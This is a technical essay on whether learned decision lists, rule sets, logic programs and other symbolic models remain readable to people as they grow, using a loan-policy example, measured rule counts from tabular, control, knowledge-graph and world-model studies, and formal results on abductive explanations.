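# Do learned logic programs and rule sets stay readable to people at realistic scale?

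## What it means for a symbolic model to be interpretable

In symbolic machine learning, a program learns a set of logical statements from examples. Given a bank's past loans, it might produce "if the applicant missed three or more payments last year, deny the loan". A neural network trained on the same loans produces a large array of numerical weights, none of which a loan officer could use to explain a decision to a customer. Researchers often call symbolic models interpretable by nature because each statement reads as a sentence. But these models can grow to thousands of statements, and "interpretable" covers several different things a person might be able to do with a model, some of which become much harder than others as the model grows.

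### One loan policy in four forms

The basic unit is the rule: a statement that if certain conditions hold, a stated conclusion follows. A *decision list* is a chain of rules in a fixed order. The first rule that applies decides, and a default covers anyone no rule catches. Here is an invented one for small loans:

1. If the applicant missed three or more payments last year, deny.
2. If income is below 20,000 and the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
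3. If income is below 20,000, deny.
4. If existing debt is above 10,000, deny.
5. If the credit history is shorter than one year, deny.

Otherwise, approve.

A *rule set*, also called a decision set, drops the order. It is a collection of rules with a default answer and, where rules can disagree, some way to settle the conflict. The same policy as a rule set needs four grounds for denial, with approval as the default:

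- three or more missed payments;
- income below 20,000 and no guarantor;
- income of at least 20,000 and debt above 10,000;
- income of at least 20,000 and a credit history under one year.

Both versions give every applicant the same answer. The condition "income of at least 20,000" appears twice in the rule set but not in the list, because the order of the list's rules implies it. Such translations are always possible in principle. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that one can turn a decision tree, which sorts cases by a branching series of questions, into a decision list by writing each path through the tree as a rule.

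Lists and rule sets work on a table with one row per applicant, so "has a guarantor" is a yes-or-no column. A *logic program* is a set of rules, called clauses, that can also contain variables, relations between objects and recursion. It can therefore take account of who guarantees whom:

```
deny(X) :- missed(X,N), N >= 3.
deny(X) :- low_income(X), not backed(X).
deny(X) :- not low_income(X), debt(X,D), D > 10000.
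deny(X) :- not low_income(X), history(X,H), H < 1.
backed(X) :- guarantees(Y,X), not low_income(Y).
backed(X) :- guarantees(Y,X), backed(Y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. Terms such as `low_income` and `guarantees` are *predicates*, which name properties or relations. Under the last two clauses, a person is backed if they have a guarantor who has an adequate income or is also backed. The final clause is recursive because it uses `backed` to define `backed`, so backing can pass down a chain of guarantors of any length. If the program cannot prove that a person is denied, the bank approves them.

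What these clauses mean in logic can differ from what a computer does when it runs them. Suppose two poor applicants guarantee each other and nobody else guarantees either. In logic, neither is backed, but Prolog, the standard logic programming language, would loop forever, checking one applicant and then the other.

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) learns such programs from examples and background knowledge. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines the task with three sets: background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The learner searches for clauses that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. Some learners can also create predicates missing from the background knowledge, which researchers call *predicate invention*. If a learner had invented `backed`,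 the predicate would have an arbitrary name, such as `inv_1`, until a person worked out what it meant.

A *probabilistic logic program* attaches probabilities to facts or rules, so that a query has a probability of being true. Guarantors do not always pay, and in the language ProbLog one can replace the two clauses for `backed` with these:

```
0.9::pays(Y,X) :- guarantees(Y,X).
backed(X) :- pays(Y,X), not low_income(Y).
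backed(X) :- pays(Y,X), backed(Y).
```

The opening line is shorthand, described in *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013), for one uncertain fact per guarantor and applicant, each true with probability 0.9 and independent of the rest. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) describes such uncertain facts as inducing a probability distribution over ordinary programs. An applicant with two solvent guarantors yields four such programs: one where both pay (0.81), two where only one pays (0.09 each), and one where neither pays (0.01). The applicant is backed in all but the last, so the query `backed` has probability 0.99.

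### Who makes the claim

Rudin, the best-known advocate of rule lists, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) against building an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. Rudin writes that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". The main example is a decision list of three rules that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that uses more than 130 factors.

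Rudin tied the claim to *sparse* models, meaning models with few parts, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Rudin also thinks that accurate sparse models usually exist. Older learners add conditions greedily, one at a time, and Rudin thought the logical models they produced were often uninterpretable. Sparsity is not the only factor, but Rudin and Chen's group suggested that a loan model might be easier to follow as several small models, for length of credit, history of default and so on, than as one very sparse model.

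Descriptions of symbolic models as a family tend to leave out the qualification about size. For example, *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) reports the convention that decision trees, lists and sets are the most interpretable models, but doesn't mention how big they may get.

In ILP the claim is older and rests on language. Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of rule learning, laid it down as a requirement that machine induction should yield descriptions like those a human expert might write, with parts "directly interpretable in natural language"; Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, trace the idea of comprehensible models back to that postulate. Cropper and Dumančić turn the requirement into a description: since logic resembles natural language, people can easily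 read logic programs. (They also point to a stricter test, Donald Michie's, under which the learned program must improve a person's own performance.)

Their example from drug design shows roughly what "easily" means here. The ILP system Golem learned that drug A is more active than drug B if B has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5 and has flexibility above 6 at position 3, while A has polarisability 1, hydrogen donor 0 and less flexibility than B at position 3. A chemist can judge that rule, but most other people can only parse it. The claim is still current. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) presents learned rules as a way for practitioners to inspect and validate the decisions of an agent trained by trial and error.

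Neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to logic, is also said to be interpretable. In a typical design, a network turns raw input, such as a scanned payslip, into symbols such as `low_income`, and rules then operate on the symbols. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) calls symbolic representations "human-understandable by construction". In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) more cautiously regard these systems as interpretable by design when the complexity of the reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. Even then, the trace from symbols to decision is faithful only to the symbolic part and doesn't explain how the network got from the payslip to `low_income`. Their version of the claim seems right because it covers two ways interpretability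 can fail. The reasoning can become too complex for a reader to follow, and a predicate can mean something other than its name.

### Lipton's three properties, at 5 rules and at 5,000

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word, and he split transparency into three properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through all of it and reach its output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if a person can understand what each part (input, rule, weight) means on its own. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the procedure that produced it.

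Lipton argued from the limits of human cognition that rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is still the basic objection to the claim. Barredo Arrieta and Díaz-Rodríguez agree in their survey that a rule system with too many rules is not simulatable, while a network of a single neuron is. Applied to the five loan inputs, such a neuron takes five multiplications, a sum and one comparison. The objection does not apply to Rudin's three-rule list, but it does mean that the readability of one list doesn't show that rule lists in general are readable.

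**Simulatability.** The five-rule loan list needs at most six comparisons, which a loan officer can do in well under a minute. If the list grew to 5,000 similar rules, at five seconds a rule, checking an applicant who matches none of them would take nearly seven hours. An applicant who matches the first rule would still take five seconds, which is why Lipton separates a model's size from the effort of running it once. A well-balanced decision tree with 5,000 leaves settles any case in at most thirteen questions, so a person can follow one path through a tree too large to hold in mind. In a long list, a person has to check every rule up to the one that applies.

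**Decomposability.** A rule set roughly keeps this property as it grows, because each rule still means the same thing when there are 5,000 of them. Interpretable Decision Sets, a method described in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), learns short, non-overlapping rules that a reader can use independently. An ordered list lacks this property even with five rules. Sabbatini (2026), in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, points out that understanding a rule in such a list requires negating the conditions of every rule before it. Rule 4,000 therefore has 3,999 unwritten exceptions. Rule 4 of the loan list looks like "debt above 10,000, deny", but it covers only applicants who also have fewer than three missed payments and an income of at least 20,000.

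Decomposability also depends on the inputs, regardless of the number of rules. Lipton excludes models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Even a two-clause program therefore fails this test if it uses a name like `inv_1` rather than one like "debt".

**Algorithmic transparency** hardly changes between 5 rules and 5,000. CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three-rule list, minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. A reader who knows this knows that no other list achieves a better balance on those data. The objective also limits the list's length. Predicting the more common outcome for everybody errs on at most half the cases, so an optimal list of 5,000 rules requires 5,000 × λ to be at most 0.5, and λ to be at most 0.0001. But a reader can't tell from the objective whether rule 3,217 is a bad one. *Principles and Practice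 of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) uses the same term to mean understanding how the model gets from input to output. A list of any length trivially meets that definition, because the procedure is always "take the first rule that applies".

Barredo Arrieta and Díaz-Rodríguez's survey treats the three properties as nested levels. As a rule set grows, it goes from simulatable to decomposable, and then to only algorithmically transparent once readers need mathematical tools to inspect it. The survey still classifies the model as "transparent" at that point, so a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which level the model still meets.

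### Four things a reader might want to do

Lipton's properties describe models, but a person who asks for an interpretable model usually has a task in mind. People use "interpretable" to refer to at least four tasks: predicting one output, explaining one output, finding an error, and ruling out a whole class of behaviour.

Suppose an applicant has an income of 19,000, a guarantor, a debt of 12,000, no missed payments and ten years of credit history. *Predicting* the output of the five-rule list is easy. Rule 2 applies, so the bank approves the application.

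*Explaining* the output seems just as easy, because rule 2 is the reason. This can remain easy even when the rule set is very large. Rudin observes that a rule set for denying loans might contain hundreds of rules, yet one rule that applies is enough to tell a rejected customer why. However, her example assumes that nobody needs a reason for an approval. A loan is approved by default when no rule applies, so explaining an approval requires showing that every ground for denial fails. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, therefore count a model as interpretable only if both kinds of decision always have short explanations.

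*Finding an error* requires only a reader who knows the subject and one bad case or suspicious part of the model. Lipton describes an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated such patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. A reader who finds one such error still does not know how many others remain.

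*Ruling out a class of behaviour* means showing that something never happens, for any input. For example, a bank might reasonably demand that a higher income never turn an approval into a denial. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use this demand to illustrate what they call a verification query, a question about a classifier's overall behaviour rather than a request to explain one decision.

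The five-rule list violates it. If the applicant gets a raise from 19,000 to 21,000 and nothing else changes, rules 2 and 3 no longer apply, rule 4 does, and the bank denies the loan. A loan officer can predict both outcomes correctly and quote a sensible-looking rule for each, yet may never notice that the raise caused the denial. The flaw comes from the order of the rules, and moving rules 4 and 5 to directly after rule 1 removes it without changing their wording.

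A careful reader can check the five-rule list by hand for every kind of applicant. The list depends on five yes-or-no tests, which makes 32 kinds, and a table of 32 rows fits on a page. If 5,000 rules used 100 such tests, there could be up to 2^100 kinds, or about 10^30. An officer who correctly predicted a thousand outcomes would have tested at most a thousand of these kinds.

People can also verify a property of a rule set that is too large for them to work through as a whole. Suppose each of the 5,000 rules is a ground for denial and approval is the default. If no rule contains a lower limit on income, a raise can only make grounds for denial stop applying, so the bank is guaranteed that a raise will never turn an approval into a denial. A text search for lower limits on income is enough to check this. The same search on the four-rule version of the loan policy finds "income of at least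 20,000 and debt above 10,000", the condition that breaks the guarantee.

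## Measurements of how large learned rule models grow

The loan policy with 5,000 rules is hypothetical, but real learners produce anywhere from one rule to several million, and the kind of data explains much of the difference. The number of rules is only a rough measure of size, since one rule can be a single comparison and another a dozen lines of Python, but it is still useful because the range is so wide.

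### Tabular data

Rule models learned from tables are usually small. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) compared twelve interpretable learners on eight tables. The tasks included predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a credit customer will repay within two years, and whether an adult in a census earns more than $50,000. The strongest rule learner was SLIPPER, which dates from 1999. SLIPPER learns one rule at a time, each time giving more weight to the training examples that its existing rules get wrong. To classify a case, it adds up the weights of the rules that apply. It kept an average of seven rules with 250 training examples and nine with 2,000.

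Kumar and colleagues then replaced SLIPPER's search with a language model. In each round, their system, CLIPPER, shows the language model at most 100 examples and asks it for one rule, written as a short Python function. CLIPPER does not use the language model once it has the rules.

The median CLIPPER rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the variant and the amount of training data. The variant that received the most statistical help produced between 1 and 74 rules per run across 70 training runs on 2,000 examples, with a median of 10.5 and a mean of 17.4. The extra rules did not improve accuracy. This variant got 21.5% of test cases wrong on average, compared with 21.3% for SLIPPER, which produced about half as many rules.

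These low counts are partly due to the setup. The training sets had at most 2,000 rows, and SLIPPER allows fewer than 100 rounds and picks the number by testing on held-out training data. In other systems, language models write far more rules. According to Kumar and colleagues, FeatLLM typically generates 200 rules per class from at most 64 examples and feeds the rules into a second classifier.

Rules for text can also be much longer than rules for tables. In one experiment, CLIPPER learned to extract ten quantities, such as age and sodium level, from patients' notes. It needed about six rules per quantity, and a typical rule was twelve lines of Python. The rules for a single quantity came to a median of about 80 lines. The best setting scored 93.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of extracted values that were correct with the share of wanted values that the rules found.

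### Control

In control tasks, the number of rules depends on how finely the rules must divide the possible situations. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, trained neural networks on three standard control problems and translated each network into an ordered list of Prolog clauses. The translation divides the observed values of each input, such as the angle of a pole, into B equal-frequency bins. Each clause checks whether inputs fall above or below certain cut points between bins, then names an action. Increasing B from 2 to 12 raises the number of cut points per input from one, at the median, to eleven, so the list can match the network more closely.

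A list learned only from situations the network encountered will soon make a mistake and reach situations unlike those in its training data. The procedure therefore also runs the list, records what the network would have done in the situations the list reached, and relearns the list from the combined data.

In Acrobot, a motor swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height, and the score drops by one point for each step this takes. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and the score rises by one point for each step the pole stays upright, up to 500. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land softly.

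| Task | Inputs | Clauses at B = 2 | Score | Clauses at B = 12 | Score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | about 12 | −87.2 | about 85 | −84.7 | −84.3 |
| CartPole | 4 | 9 | about 210 | about 120 | 479.6 | 489.8 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 20 | −201 | about 300 | 155 | 221 |

On Acrobot, some 70 extra clauses save only two or three steps, so the short list performs almost as well. On CartPole, the first few extra clauses matter most. A list of about 34 clauses, at B = 3, scores 473.3, just under the 475 that counts as solving the task, and the next 85 or so clauses add only six points. On LunarLander, the extra clauses turn a crash into an imperfect landing, but even 300 of them don't match the network's performance.

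The nine-clause CartPole list shows that a model can read well and still perform badly. It pushes the cart toward the side on which the pole is tipping, as a textbook would recommend, and it agrees with the network on about 90% of held-out situations. But it almost never completes the task because its small errors accumulate over hundreds of steps, which a reader could not tell from the clauses alone.

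Garrido-Merchán also proved a result about why the lists grow. If a bank denies a loan whenever the debt is more than half the applicant's income, the boundary between approval and denial is a slanted line on a chart of income against debt. Rules that compare one quantity with a fixed threshold can produce only horizontal and vertical edges, so they approximate the line with a staircase, and halving the error takes twice as many steps.

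The number of rules needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. In a grid with B intervals for each of d inputs, a slanted boundary passes through roughly B^(d−1) cells, while the error shrinks in proportion to 1/B. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of rules by 2^(d−1), which is 8 for CartPole's four inputs and 128 for LunarLander's eight.

In the worst case, B = 12 would give on the order of 1,700 rules for CartPole and 36 million for LunarLander, while the learned lists had about 120 and 300. But keeping the LunarLander list that short meant it agreed with the network in only about 78% of situations.

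Better predicates can prevent much of this growth. In another of Garrido-Merchán's tasks, DoorKey, an agent on a grid has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Decision trees that tested the coordinates of the agent and the objects had a median of 359 or 387 leaves, depending on the tree learner. Prolog lists that used predicates such as `facing_key` and `nav` (which gives the next move on the shortest path to an object) had a median of nine clauses.

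The short list also scored higher, with 0.950 on the 8×8 training grid against 0.612 and 0.505 for the trees. On a 16×16 grid, which none of the models had seen, it scored 0.988 and the trees scored zero. Trees that could use the relational features did about as well as the Prolog list and had only 17 and 14 leaves, so the list's advantages came from those features, not Prolog.

But Garrido-Merchán wrote that vocabulary by hand, and `nav` hides a search algorithm. In a related task, the learned list had eight clauses, while the program around it had 133 lines. A count of learned clauses leaves out those lines, which a reader also needs to know what the agent will do.

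A clause count can also overstate how much a reader has to understand. One clause in a published DoorKey list makes the agent toggle the door if it is facing the door and carrying the key. The next makes it toggle the door if it is facing the door, with or without the key, so deleting the first clause would change nothing.

### Relational data

The largest rule sets come from knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts of the form relation(subject, object), such as worksFor(Anna, Google). These graphs are always incomplete, and the usual task is to predict the missing facts. AnyBURL, the best-known rule learner for this task, samples a path through the graph, writes it as a rule about particular individuals, and generalises the rule by replacing individuals with variables (*Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, 2020). For example, if Ed lives in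 the Netherlands and speaks Dutch, it could form the rule that anyone who lives in the Netherlands speaks Dutch. Each rule gets a *confidence*, the share of its predictions that are already in the graph.

In *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) compared ways of combining AnyBURL's rules for four standard graphs. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. A query whose correct answer is ranked third, for example, scores 1/3.

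| Graph | Rules | Score using the five most confident rules | Score using every rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 5,084,903 | 0.347 | 0.333 |
| WNRR | 97,329 | 0.499 | 0.446 |
| Codex-M | 7,409,385 | 0.317 | 0.290 |
| Yago3-10 | 6,692,784 | 0.560 | 0.456 |

FB15k-237 has about 272,000 training facts, so the model contains almost nineteen rules for each one. At five seconds a rule, a person would need about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work, to read every rule once.

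Single predictions are much more manageable than whole rule sets. Betz and colleagues observe that more than one rule usually predicts a given fact, and that the number can be large. But on all four graphs, scoring a candidate by its five most confident rules worked better than using every rule that applied, probably because many of the rules are near-duplicates. In their running example, two of the three rules suggesting that Anna works for Google largely overlap. One applies because Google is in the same place as her university, and the other because Google cooperates with her university. The third applies because she was an intern at Google.

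To find out why the model made one prediction, a person can read roughly five rules. Another query will use a different five, so understanding what the model might predict in general means dealing with all five million.

The individual rules are often easy to read. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) gives an AnyBURL rule that a drug associated with tachycardia is also associated with hypotension. The rule held in 150 of 238 training cases (63%), and a pharmacologist could assess it quickly. But inference with the whole rule set took up to 12 hours on 76 processors, and allowing rules to be one step longer required too much computation to be practical.

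AnyBURL's models are large partly because their rules can mention individuals. Betz and colleagues give the example of a rule that people who live in London speak English. A model made of such rules needs separate ones for Paris, Madrid and so on, until it resembles a database more than a theory. If the graph recorded the main language of each city, one rule with variables could replace them all. As in DoorKey, whether a short rule set exists therefore depends on which predicates are available.

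ILP systems that look for a single compact program produce much smaller models. Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021, tries small programs first. It uses each failure to rule out other programs that must also fail, and continues until it finds one that fits the examples. Its early test problems included finding the last element of a list and checking whether a list is in order, which take only two or three clauses. The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program length, so the search gets much harder as the target program grows. In 2023, Cropper and Céline Hocquette still described learning programs with many rules as a major challenge.

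The examples in the ILP literature are therefore readable partly because these systems succeed mainly on problems that have short solutions, and those solutions get published. AnyBURL, which keeps large numbers of imperfect rules, can handle graphs on which no short program fits the facts, but its output is much harder to read than a page of Prolog.

### World models and logic gates

A world model predicts how the world will respond to an action. It is likely to be large because it has to cover everything that might happen, not just one decision. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write world models as Python code for two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The method produces hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. One program might make the player die on touching a skull, while another might set the player's speed when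 moving left on a platform. The method then fits a numerical weight for each program and discards those with low weights. For Montezuma's Revenge, more than 4,000 lines of code remained.

An earlier system, WorldCoder, writes one program for the whole game. Its model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, which a programmer could read in a few minutes, but it was badly wrong. It let the player fly around the map and sometimes included a bullet-firing ability that the game does not have. On 1,000 frames from random play, WorldCoder predicted the complete next observation correctly 10% of the time and PoE-World 31%. For individual attributes of moving objects, WorldCoder was correct 58% of the time and PoE-World 76%.

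A planner using the longer model collected the key, the first reward in the game, in five of nine attempts, while a planner using WorldCoder's model never did. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed a set of constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, the planner succeeded in only two of nine attempts, but the model's share of correct predictions fell only from 31% to 30%.

These 4,000 lines also exclude object detection. The programs receive a list of objects with positions and speeds instead of pixels, and the researchers had to patch the object detector by hand for each game. On Pong, an easier game, the planner using the symbolic model lost by about 12 points on average, while a neural network trained for 20 million steps won by 17.

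Logic gate networks are the extreme case of a fully symbolic model that people cannot read. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced the differentiable version in 2022. Each unit takes two yes-or-no inputs and computes one of the sixteen possible logical functions of them, such as "a and not b". During training, each unit is a blend of all sixteen functions, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust the proportions. Afterwards, each unit keeps only the function with the largest share, which leaves a plain logic circuit.

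In 2024, Petersen's group reported a network of this kind that used 61 million gates to classify 86.29% of the images correctly in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Every gate could be written as a rule, such as "if a holds and b does not, then c holds". The circuit has no fuzzy weights left, and anyone can follow a single gate. But a, b and c are unnamed bits derived from pixels or the outputs of other gates. Reading the whole circuit at five seconds a gate would take about 42 working years, and the reader would learn little about how it recognises a category such as frogs.

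### The argument that a small model usually exists

Rudin argues that a learner that returns a thousand rules may have missed a much smaller model that is just as accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many good models for the same data the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given class whose error is within some margin, say one percentage point, of the best. Rudin argues that this set is usually large for a finite dataset, and that a large set of varied models is likely to include an interpretable one.

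Suppose only one in a million of all the models under consideration is nearly as accurate as the best. With 100 yes-or-no conditions, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × 2^4, or about 15.5 million, different lists of three one-condition rules and a default. If those lists were a random sample of all the models, the chance that none of them was nearly as accurate as the best would be (1 − 10^−6)^15,500,000, which is less than one in five million.

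The argument's weak point is its assumption of a random sample, because short lists have a lot in common and can all fail together. Garrido-Merchán's theorem shows that when the true boundary is slanted and only threshold tests are available, every short list misses it in the same way. The argument makes it plausible that a small model exists, but someone still has to find one.

CORELS finds a rule list and proves that it is optimal, and the method of *generalized optimal sparse decision trees* does the same for trees. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the tree method as producing smaller trees than the usual greedy methods while remaining competitive in accuracy. Such proofs are useful even when the small model does poorly. If the best short list is three points worse than a larger model on the training data, the user knows that more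 searching among lists of that kind won't close the gap.

### Where the argument holds

Recent tests on recidivism data mostly support Rudin's three-rule CORELS list, though it was modestly less accurate than the best alternatives. When Kumar and colleagues trained ten older rule and tree learners on data from 1,200 defendants, six had error rates between 32.4% and 33.3%. This is what we would expect from a large Rashomon set, a group of quite different models that are almost equally accurate. CORELS had an error rate of 34.8%, compared with 31.8% for the best CLIPPER variant, a difference of about 30 mistakes per thousand defendants.

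Across the seven larger tables, CORELS averaged 23.0% error with 1,200 training examples, SLIPPER 22.0%, and the best of the older learners 21.7%. The very short lists from CORELS therefore had about one percentage point more error than the best older learner, and SLIPPER's sets of roughly eight weighted rules closed most of that gap. For tables like these, Rudin seems to be right that people rarely need a large model.

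Some datasets are exceptions to these averages. On the credit data, CORELS did 3.2 points worse than the best older learner. On a dataset for predicting whether high-school students will go to college, with 250 training examples, CORELS misclassified 24.9% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the best learner. SLIPPER misclassified 17.2%, so CORELS's higher error there may be due more to the form of its rules than to having too few of them.

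A small model can also match a larger one's error rate without having learned anything useful. On a stroke dataset, six of the ten learners had the same error rate, 4.9%. About 4.9% of the patients in that dataset had a stroke, so a model with no rules that always predicts "no stroke" would do equally well. That model would be easy to read but would not help a doctor identify strokes.

Broader benchmarks are consistent with the recidivism results. Billa and colleagues ran seven interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking because the methods' results overlapped heavily. Methods that search for sparse models did take significantly longer to train. Billa and colleagues also cite a comparison by Sven Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That study concentrated on additive models, which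 sum one curve per input, so it is better evidence for interpretable models in general than for short rule lists.

Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, want to make the comparison routine by gathering equally accurate models, then choosing among them for interpretability and ethical properties such as fairness. This is sensible for tabular data, where training many models takes little compute.

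### Where nobody has settled it

There is less evidence from data other than tables, and some of it conflicts with the results on tables. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes rules, on the task of sorting bank customers' questions into five types. RuleChef usually produced one broad text pattern per type, which is about as compact as a model can be. Its patterns covered only about half of the test questions, and its error stayed between 35% and 40% with 100 or more training examples. CLIPPER's error was 8.0% with 200 examples. RuleChef's five patterns were not enough for this task, though a different set of five might be.

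The control results have the same limitation. Garrido-Merchán built the lists greedily, one clause at a time, so a shorter CartPole list with the same score may well exist. Decision trees outscored the lists on CartPole by more than 75 points on average across resolutions, but the trees were larger. A single rule that compared a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold could represent any one slanted boundary exactly. The rule would be short, but the reader would have to make sense of the weights.

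For knowledge graphs, the limited evidence is mixed on whether accurate prediction needs so many rules. In the biomedical study, AnyBURL's accuracy was close to its peak after as little as 200 seconds of learning, which suggests that the rules it found later added little. But Betz and colleagues also tested AMIE3, a learner that kept fewer rules, and it did worse on all four graphs. With the best simple scoring method, it reached 0.292 on FB15k-237, against 0.349 for AnyBURL. AMIE3 also searches for rules differently, so the gap could reflect which rules it kept rather than how many. A fairer test would be to find the smallest subset of AnyBURL's five million rules that predicts almost as well as the full set.

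It is even harder to judge how much of a world model's length is necessary, because the comparison between WorldCoder and PoE-World involves only one short, bad program and one long, better one. Montezuma's Revenge has many separate mechanics, such as ladders, and a model will make wrong predictions about any it leaves out. Some of PoE-World's 4,000 lines are surely redundant, but the success of a three-rule model for recidivism is no reason to expect a hundred-line model of the game to be nearly as accurate. Reoffending is hard to predict from a few columns of data, so additional rules soon stop helping, whereas a video game's rules are mostly fixed and each one that a model gets right improves its predictions.

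For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of stored examples, rather than a rule list over pixels. A person can then see which resemblance led to the answer. This may be a good way to make image models interpretable, but the whole model is no longer a short set of readable rules.

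## Formal results on what can be read off a rule

Each rule in a decision list applies only if no earlier rule does, so the rule that applied to a case may not be the whole reason for the answer. In the five-rule loan list, rule 2 approves an applicant with a low income, a guarantor and no missed payments. Rule 2 doesn't mention missed payments, but a complete reason for the approval has to include the clean payment record, because rule 1 would have applied first if the applicant had missed four payments.

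Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors have made this complaint precise. They define a complete reason, then work out when a person can find one by looking at the rules.

### Abductive explanations

Suppose a model κ gives an answer κ(x) to every possible input x, and someone asks why it gave its answer to one particular input v. A set X of features is *sufficient* if every input that shares v's values on those features gets the same answer:

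for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any one of them is removed. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) points out that this makes the search simpler. One can start with all m features and try dropping each in turn, which takes m checks instead of one for every possible subset.

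An input can have several abductive explanations of different lengths. If an applicant has four missed payments, a low income and no guarantor, the missed payments alone guarantee a denial, and so do the low income and the lack of a guarantor together. Both sets qualify because neither would still guarantee a denial if any feature were removed from it.

In the decision tree "if x1 then 1, else if x2 then 1, else 0", the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 follows a path with two conditions and gets the answer 1. But x2 = 1 guarantees that answer whatever x1 is, so a reader who quotes the whole path gives a true reason that includes an unnecessary condition, x1 = 0.

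A decision list can mislead in the other direction, because the rule that applies may omit conditions the answer depends on. For example, the list "if a then 1, else if b then 0, else if c then 1, else 0" gives the answer 1 for the input a = 0, b = 0, c = 1. The third rule applies, and its only condition is c = 1. But c = 1 doesn't guarantee the answer 1, because the second rule gives 0 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. The abductive explanation is b = 0 and c = 1. The value of a doesn't matter, because if a were 1, the first rule would also give 1.

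In longer lists the explanation can drop some of the rule's conditions and add others. Marques-Silva prints this list of seven rules over six yes-or-no features:

1. If x1 and x3, answer 1.
2. If x2, x4 and x6, answer 0.
3. If x3 but not x1, answer 1.
4. If x4 and x6, answer 0.
5. If neither x1 nor x3, answer 1.
6. If x6, answer 0.
7. Otherwise, answer 1.

Suppose x2, x4 and x6 hold and the other features do not. Rule 2 applies, but its three conditions don't guarantee the answer 0, because rule 1 would apply first if x1 and x3 also held. One abductive explanation is that x4 and x6 hold and x3 does not. This explanation includes x3, which rule 2 doesn't mention, and omits x2, because rule 4 would give the same answer if x2 did not hold. To see that x2 doesn't matter, a reader has to check the rules below rule 2 as well as those above it.

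Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, describe a safer procedure that a person could follow by hand. The reader takes the conditions of the rule that applied, then goes through every earlier rule with a different answer and adds the first of its conditions that the input fails. The result is always sufficient, but it often contains needless conditions. On lists from CN2, a standard rule learner, the share of needless conditions in the results averaged about 50% on the worst dataset. The reader must also go back through the list for every case, which is slow if the list has 2,000 rules.

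### Needless conditions in trees

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that needless conditions can make up almost an entire path in a decision tree. The function they used is equivalent to a policy of denying a loan if the applicant ticks any of m boxes on a form. A tree for this policy has to test the boxes one after another, because a ticked box decides the outcome and an unticked one leaves the same problem with one box fewer. If an applicant ticked only the box that the tree tests last, their path has m conditions, although that box alone guarantees the denial. With 20 boxes, 19 of the 20 conditions are needless.

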